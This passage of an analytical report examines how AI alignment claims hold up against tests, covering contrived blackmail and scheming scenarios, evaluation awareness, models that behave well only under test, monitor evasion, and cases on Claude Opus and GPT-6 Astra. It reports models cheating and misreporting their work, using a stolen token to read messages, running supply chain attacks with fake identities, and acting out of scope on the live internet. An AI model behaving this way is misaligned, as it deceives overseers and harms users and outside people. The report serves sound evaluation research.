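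The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, setting up a goal conflict, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. Where goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they raised misconduct in 92% of cases. This consistency across models and environments favours a mechanism over an accident of wording. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything also made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond to prominent parts of the story more than they calculate consequences, though they add that this feature was subtler than the others, so the models may have missed it. These results suggest that an assigned goal may explain more of the blackmail than a wish to survive does.

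Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation, with most models between 30% and 70%, and there was no clear trend as models became more capable. Even a consistent effect doesn't reveal a motive. In an environment where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase, recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. In the transcripts where they didn't send it, they were often asking the user for clarification, which may be sensible when people disagree.

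A larger set of scenarios gave similar results on goals. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on 400 scenarios, varying the long-term goal, the pressure on the agent, hints about how to pursue the goal, and the oversight. Adding a long-term goal increased scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal the developers didn't intend, more than any other change. Pressure often led agents to reason about scheming without doing it, and hints helped them act on that reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen models schemed in nearly every run after a light hint, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints.

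The size of the goal effect is less certain than its direction. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed when given a goal and a light hint. Some of the drop in scheming after they removed the goal is therefore due to the same statistical effect that misled the researcher with 20 wordings. Agents still schemed at a non-trivial rate with every feature switched off, but those scenarios had also passed this filter.

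### Newer models and more realistic tests

An informal replication used Anthropic's published code to test five newer models, from late 2025, in the blackmail scenario and two others, about leaking information and letting an executive die. Each combination of model, scenario and goal was run ten times. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never did harm. Gemini 3 Pro did the most, and tended to treat the scenarios as puzzles. Warning models not to harm people, or threatening to shut them down if they did, made little difference. Ranking the model's goals clearly, so that they no longer conflicted, helped more, and stricter rankings helped most. The content of the goal hardly mattered, as long as the model had one.

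The five goal settings and three scenarios give 150 runs of each model per version of the experiment. No failures in 150 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. These two models may also behave better only in scenarios that resemble a famous one. Järviniemi and colleagues found a small hint of such an effect when the most capable models behaved slightly differently under instructions that used a label for private reasoning common in published alignment tests.

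Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) instead made the scenario less contrived in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*. Their honeypot tests placed real-looking opportunities for misconduct in coding tasks within Google DeepMind's own alignment research code. Gemini models didn't scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt gave them a hidden goal, or explicitly encouraged them to pursue goals or think about their own situation. The models seldom suspected a test, and when they did, it was usually because of those prompts, not the code.

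A Gemini model did badly in the blackmail scenarios, while Gemini models, though not necessarily the same version, behaved well in realistic tasks until someone changed the prompt. If misconduct depends on the goals people assign, a developer can count how many customers' instructions assign a goal and leave no room for anything else. One experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe told the model that "nothing else matters" besides its goal. An ambitious salesman could easily write the same thing, so this part of the contrived scenario is reachable in real use. The developer can also forbid such instructions and list the ban among the conditions the claim holds fixed.

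### Good behaviour in tests

Contrivance can also make a model look better than it is. In most runs of the informal replication, Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised a test. If that happened in 120 of 150 runs, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and no failures in 30 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, trained two models to follow a written rule against covert actions, such as lying, secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that, across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the training also made the models mention more often that they might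 be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore occur only when a model suspects a test.

The share of test runs in which a model suspects a test limits how much misconduct that suspicion can hide. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of its test runs and suspects a test in a share a of them. Even if all the misconduct happened in the runs where it suspected nothing, the misconduct rate in those runs would be r/(1 − a). If r is 0.4%, that rate is at most 0.5% when a is 20%, so suspicion hardly matters, but it could be as high as 8% when a is 95%.

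The limit is only as good as the estimate of a, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity, whatever they write. Outside measurements are also fragile. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), from LASR Labs, reports that which models appear best at spotting tests can depend on which model produced the examples of real conversations. A question that measures this ability well in one model can do little better than guessing with another. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model may be able to sort other conversations into tests and real use without recognising its own situation.

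The runs in which a model shows no suspicion of being tested may also be the ones that tempt it less. In Järviniemi and colleagues' environments, the Claude 4.5 models were more likely to mention a test when there was a goal conflict, and goal conflict is also one of the main causes of misconduct.

Training can make a model more likely to suspect it is being tested, even if no one intends this. OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported in March 2026 that during part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. In one test of falsifying records, misconduct fell from 95.2% at that stage to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about outside graders or overseers fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers can't yet say whether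 o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write such thoughts down.

That kind of reasoning is rare in actual use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. So a test in which a fifth of the runs contain it differs from ordinary use in a way that may matter.

Researchers still dispute how much it matters that a model can recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. That seems to conflict with the OpenAI and Apollo result, but both could be right, since another study the paper cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Some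 evaluators already treat the problem as serious. One outside organisation declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was in a test.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. If it thinks the executive is fictional, it may blackmail him because nobody will suffer, as a player might in a game. If models recognise the test, the 96% rate can therefore be too high an estimate of real behaviour, just as a rate of zero can be too low.

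### Models that behave well only when tested

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this difficulty. If a model's behavior can depend on a signal correlated with being tested, such as a phrase typical of tests or an unusually tidy set of files, then no finite set of tests that all contain the signal can distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when the signal is present.

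To show that such models can exist, he used ordinary training to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, comply when a prompt was openly identified as an evaluation and behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. He built this model on purpose, so it isn't evidence that developers produce such models by accident. He also doesn't conclude that behavioural tests are useless, since they still find failures and can put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves in the conditions tested.

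The proof depends on the signal, so it doesn't cover a test that gives the model exactly the input it would receive in real use. OpenAI's replays of its employees' coding sessions came close, but replays can reproduce only what has already happened. A developer who wants to know what an agent would do with the power to shut down a hospital has few real sessions to copy, and a convincing imitation of the hospital is hard to build.

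### Evidence that would connect them

One way to connect a contrived scenario with real use is to remove its contrivances one at a time, measure the rate of misconduct at each step, and estimate how often each version occurs in practice. The table uses invented numbers for an agent that does 10 million tasks a month.

| Version of the scenario | Tasks a month | Rate of misconduct | Incidents a month |
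|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, threat of replacement, no harmless way out | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Goal and threat, harmless ways out left open | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Goal only | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Most of the incidents come from the middle version of the scenario, and the mildest and most extreme versions contribute few. If the misconduct had stopped as soon as a harmless way out appeared, the original result would still refute a claim about every possible input but would have almost no effect on a claim about ordinary use. The developer needs records of real use to fill in the second column, and can check the same records for the predicted incidents. If about six turn up in a month, the proposed mechanism has passed a test that the researchers who proposed it didn't design. Forecasting methods for rare behaviour can help with the last row, where a sample of a few thousand runs would probably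 contain no incidents.

None of this rules out a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, and Santos-Grueiro concludes that doing so requires evidence from inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had trained the difference into the model. A tester could make the same adjustment to an ordinary model and see whether misconduct rises. If it doesn't, the model might behave no worse outside tests, or the adjustment might have missed the part that recognises them. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers often don't have.

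## How four current cases fare under each domain

Developers can't yet rule out that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, but they still have to decide whether to release it, and they publish judgments such as "low risk" and "better aligned". These judgments don't specify how much misconduct is acceptable, so the verdicts here use invented limits, which are fairly generous. In expected use, a model passes if it commits serious misconduct in at most one task in 1,000. In each kind of reachable situation, the limit is one attempt in 100, because such situations are rarer. The same limit applies to a more capable successor. Over all possible inputs, a model fails if even one input regularly brings out misconduct.

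### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

In its system card, Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 "a broadly well-aligned model, with low rates of undesirable behavior." Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with its own *System Card* (2026) and a *Sabotage Risk Report* on whether it might sabotage people's work. Anthropic found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Opus 4.6 and only limited misalignment that depended on context.

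In April 2026, Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, described the same two models very differently in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He found that they oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. They often cheat on very difficult tasks without making this clear.

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that other tasks could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. It presented this as a way to stay compatible with older code. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it admitted that it hadn't. In another case, several runs of a model worked on the same problem, and one got a much better score by blatantly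 cheating. The model that merged their work didn't mention this until he asked. On some sets of tasks, he has seen Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

Greenblatt says his use is unlike typical use. He often gives models very difficult work that no program can easily check, and leaves them running for long periods without supervision. He expects fewer of these problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary software tasks. Anthropic's low rates and his high ones could therefore both be correct. If one task in 1,000 were like his and the model cheated on half of them, those tasks would raise its overall rate by 0.05 percentage points, which is within the tolerance for expected use. On his kind of task, the same model's cheating rate would be 50 times the tolerance for reachable situations.

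He doesn't think the difference in use explains the whole gap. He attributes part of it to Anthropic relying too much on its own metrics and its staff's experience, and he suspects that commercial incentives or other biases may explain some of the rest.

Anthropic's measurements could also be missing misconduct in typical use. In Greenblatt's experience, a second model reviewing the work is much more likely to overlook cheating if nobody tells it what kind to look for. If Anthropic's graders have the same weakness, its measured rates of misconduct are too low even for the situations it tested. Someone could check this by rerunning Anthropic's tests with graders told to look for the kinds of cheating he describes.

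Some of the disagreement is about what counts as misconduct. Greenblatt doesn't believe the models are pursuing a coherent hidden goal or sabotaging work on purpose, which fits Anthropic's finding. He thinks training rewarded work that looked successful, and the models learned habits that make their work look good. He would still call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest. He says he often can't tell whether a particular failure is a problem of alignment or ability.

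His results also depend on the software around the model. He made Opus 4.5 complete a checklist before it could stop, and added reviewers and a planning agent that reassigned unfinished work. These measures mostly kept the model from stopping early, but they slowed the work and caused other problems. Anyone making a claim about Opus 4.5 therefore has to state whether it covers the model with such measures in place.

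Opus 4.6 was also slightly more capable than Opus 4.5. It can work with a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, compared with 200,000 for Opus 4.5. It left tasks badly incomplete much less often, but Greenblatt thinks the larger limit explains most of that, because the tendency to stop early returned at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. He also saw Opus 4.6 cheat much more than Opus 4.5, although he had started giving it tasks that make cheating more likely.

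He argues that misconduct is most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and that this limit rises as models improve. A fixed set of tests gets easier with each release, so results on it can improve while misconduct at the limit stays the same. Anthropic's own argument may also weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic cites Opus 4.6's limited reliability on complex tasks to support its claim that the model couldn't undermine the alignment assessment, and that support would not carry over to a more reliable successor.

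### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, with improvements over Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long office tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports pre-release tests and judges the model's alignment risk by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview."

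A risk rating is different from a rate of misconduct. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from deployment "remain low given our current mitigations", so the claim assumes those mitigations are in place. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic, its attempt has a 1% chance of being good enough to succeed, and the safeguards fail 10% of the time. The risk is then one in 100,000. If a successor is equally likely to make an attempt but has a 20% chance of making a good enough one, the risk is one in 5,000. A developer might call both risks low, but would also have to report that the second is higher.

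A model could misbehave every day, for example by overselling its work, and still have a very low chance of causing a catastrophe. A low rating of this kind therefore can't show whether Opus 5 meets the tolerance of one serious failure in 1,000 tasks.

The comparison with Fable 5 also carries over anything Anthropic missed in that model. Anthropic releases its most capable models in two forms. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards. It says that Anthropic released previous models of this class in the same way, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were apparently also one model.

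Mythos 5 was responsible for the malicious package in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Anthropic disclosed the incident six days after the date of the Opus 5 card and had not foreseen it in its audits. Opus 5 may not share the flaw, but a finding of no *new* concerns can't rule out an old one that nobody had noticed.

### GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

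OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an estimate for expected use, though only within OpenAI. Researchers used the company's replay method to have Astra and Sol each redo the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks from employees. A monitor graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. In one such case, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

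Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and none at level 4, a rate of 0.063%, which is within the tolerance of 0.1%. Sol received 73, or 0.135%, which is just outside it. Allowing for chance, Astra's true rate on such tasks is probably between 0.04% and 0.09%.

Levels 1 and 2 include overstating confidence and claiming success too readily, which make up much of what Greenblatt saw in Claude. Astra received flags at these levels on 13.62% of the tasks. If the flagged behavior counts as serious misconduct, Astra's rate is more than 100 times the tolerance for expected use.

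Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Even if all 34 serious flags came from the tasks without such awareness, the rate in those tasks would be about 0.07%, so the suspicion Astra wrote down can't have lowered the overall rate much. Suspicion it didn't write down might have had a larger effect. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks are a better guide to risk inside the company than to the safety of the public release.

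### Results that favour each model

Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it in simulations of hard hacking challenges. In these simulations, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models stood in for the outside world, so no attack reached a real system.

In a supply chain attack, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and posted from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

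The table sets this result beside others from OpenAI's card. Apollo Research produced the figures on false labels.

| Situation | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags on employees' coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Looking for a way round a warning or a denial of access | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Harmful outcomes in office tasks, with a policy on when to ask first | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
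| Attacking a planted service during a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing a supply chain attack | UK AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol in every test except the last. OpenAI's figures alone put it above the tolerance of one in 100 in the office tasks and when it encounters a warning, though OpenAI notes that the warnings mostly involved low stakes. Apollo considers the low rates it measured weak evidence either way, because Astra often mentioned being in a test and Apollo had only three days to test it.

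The planted service and the supply chain attack both tempt a model with a forbidden shortcut on a hacking task that may be too hard to do honestly, but the two tests rank the models in opposite orders. Skill may be part of the reason, because the institute's figure counts only completed attacks. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in the institute's later test on a well-defended simulated network, Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and Sol never succeeded.

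Training may be another reason. OpenAI built its planted-service test after the Hugging Face incident. It says it didn't create training exercises aimed at the test, although training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave a neighbouring service alone without learning to treat the open internet as off limits.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. In OpenAI's summary of the institute's findings, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute later published a higher rate, 29.2%, perhaps because the two figures cover different runs or different conduct.

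With the explicit wording, Astra meets the tolerance of one in 100, though 500 runs are too few to rule out a slightly higher rate. Without that wording, its rate is 12 times the tolerance. OpenAI similarly attributes misconduct in coding tasks to models' tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. A claim about reachable situations has to include those where operators forget to forbid something, unless the developer adds the wording automatically and holds it fixed.

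The simulation may have affected the result, since Astra sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that its targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act towards real ones. But models in earlier incidents had misjudged whether their targets were real, and the institute was still studying how much believing that targets are fake affects Astra.

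### Whether the filters belong to the system

The institute tested the model with the filters that block hacking switched off. If the claim is about the product, a defender of Astra could fairly reply that ordinary customers never use the model in that state. The filters would have to stop about 97% of the attacks to bring a rate of 29.2% down to one in 100. The institute accepts that OpenAI built its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but its test can't show how many attacks they would stop.

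OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol is about the model itself, so OpenAI can't dismiss the institute's result on the grounds that the institute tested without system-level safeguards. OpenAI also left those safeguards out when it tested whether Astra obeys restrictions, in order to see the model's own behaviour.

The defence also does not cover every place where the model runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI with the filters off, and laboratories will keep switching filters off to measure a model's full ability. OpenAI says the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as release. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so a claim about the model and its filters together can be true of one and false of the other.

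OpenAI has added a second safeguard, which monitors the model itself for misconduct. It covers every customer session in which Astra uses tools, and it checks the model's reasoning and actions. But OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. A claim that assumes the monitor stays the same may therefore become false as models improve, even if their motives don't change.

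### The July runs on the live internet

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the institute's finding that every model it tested tried to cheat on at least some of its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Cheating meant taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited.

AISI runs hacking tests on simulated networks, and it had also given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. According to its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts on two challenges between 25 and 28 July. Some of these actions were against real people and organisations. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

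In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply chain attack. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents the same day.

OpenAI says two of the 19 instances involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. The institute meant everything beyond the simulated networks to be off limits, but the agents could connect to much more. As in the Astra tests, the institute had switched off OpenAI's hacking filters.

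The rate for any single model can't be calculated from these runs without knowing how many of the 122 attempts it made. None of the recorded actions came from Astra, but they show that the situation in the Astra simulation can occur in practice, since hacking agents have now had unintended or poorly bounded access to the outside world at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute. It remains uncertain how far the models understood that they were dealing with real people.

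The institute ran its later test on the well-defended network with internet access turned off. That protected outsiders, but the test therefore can't show whether Astra would have left the network if it could. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended, so even careful testers had again misjudged what their agents could reach.

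### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

Reporting on work is part of nearly every task, so the complaint about reporting fits a claim about expected use. A model can go beyond its authorisation only when it has access that its task doesn't need, as Astra did when it found the service's secret token. The complaint about authorisation could therefore be about expected use if such access is common among customers, or about reachable situations if it is rare but dangerous. Neither complaint is about strange inputs from attackers or a far more capable successor. OpenAI tests for both,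 but its explanation gave no failure rate, so outsiders can't work out what tolerance it applied.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. Thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks similar scores mean that developers are losing ground.

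OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of its poor reporting, but released GPT-6.2 even though its reporting was worse than GPT-6's. GPT-6.2 may report its work better than GPT-6.1 did, staying within scope may have mattered more to the decision, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard. Only a comparison of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests would settle this.

GPT-6.1 is also evidence about capability gains. In early September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as a significant step forward in alignment, but later that month it judged the next version, GPT-6.1, unfit for release. If OpenAI had claimed that its training reliably produces aligned successors, GPT-6.1 would have disproved that claim by the company's own standard. Internal tests caught the problem before customers had the model, which supports a narrower claim about OpenAI's release process.

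### Verdicts by domain

The table applies the four tolerances to each case. Except where noted, each verdict is for the same model weights and the same software that the model's testers used.

| Model and domain | Developer's evidence | Outside evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: expected use | Low rates of undesirable behaviour (Opus 4.5) | One heavy user expects fewer problems in ordinary coding | Probably aligned, but no rate to check |
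| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: reachable situations | Limited misconduct that depends on context (Opus 4.6) | Cheating well over half the time on some sets of hard tasks (Opus 4.6) | Misaligned |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: every possible input | No evidence | No harm in 150 contrived runs (Opus 4.5) | Unsettled |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: capability gain | Safety argument relies partly on limited reliability | More cheating in Opus 4.6, but on different tasks | Unsettled |
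| Claude Opus 5: expected use | Very low alignment risk, which isn't a rate of misconduct | No evidence | Unsettled |
| Claude Opus 5: reachable situations | No new concerning properties in tests before release | No evidence | Unsettled |
| Claude Opus 5: every possible input | No evidence | No evidence | None |
| Claude Opus 5: capability gain | Risk rated higher than before Mythos Preview | No evidence | Unsettled |
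| GPT-6 Astra: expected use | Serious flags on 0.063% of employees' tasks, minor ones on 13.62% | No evidence | Aligned inside OpenAI, if only serious misconduct counts |
| GPT-6 Astra: reachable situations | Looked for a way round 19% of warnings, safeguards off | Completed attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, filters off | Misaligned without safeguards; no evidence with them |
| GPT-6 Astra: every possible input | Resists attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Planted instructions had an 8.5% chance of working within 15 tries | Misaligned |
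| GPT-6 Astra: capability gain | GPT-6.1 shelved; GPT-6.2 similar on most tests | No evidence | Misaligned at GPT-6.1, unsettled after it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: expected use | Reporting of its work below OpenAI's standard | No evidence | Not aligned enough for OpenAI to release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: reachable situations | Staying within scope below OpenAI's standard | No evidence | Not aligned enough for OpenAI to release |
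| GPT-6.1 Astra: every possible input | No evidence | No evidence | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: capability gain | No evidence | No evidence | None |

A modest change in tolerance would change some verdicts. If the limit for expected use were one serious failure in 10,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra would fail in that domain too, because it has about six per 10,000. The verdict on its simulated attacks is much less sensitive, because the limit would have to rise to 29.2% for it to pass.

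The only measured rates for expected use come from a developer. An outside tester can invent a tempting situation and count how often a model misbehaves, but can't replay 54,218 private coding tasks without the company's records. Customers therefore have to rely on the company selling the model for the assessment most relevant to their own use.
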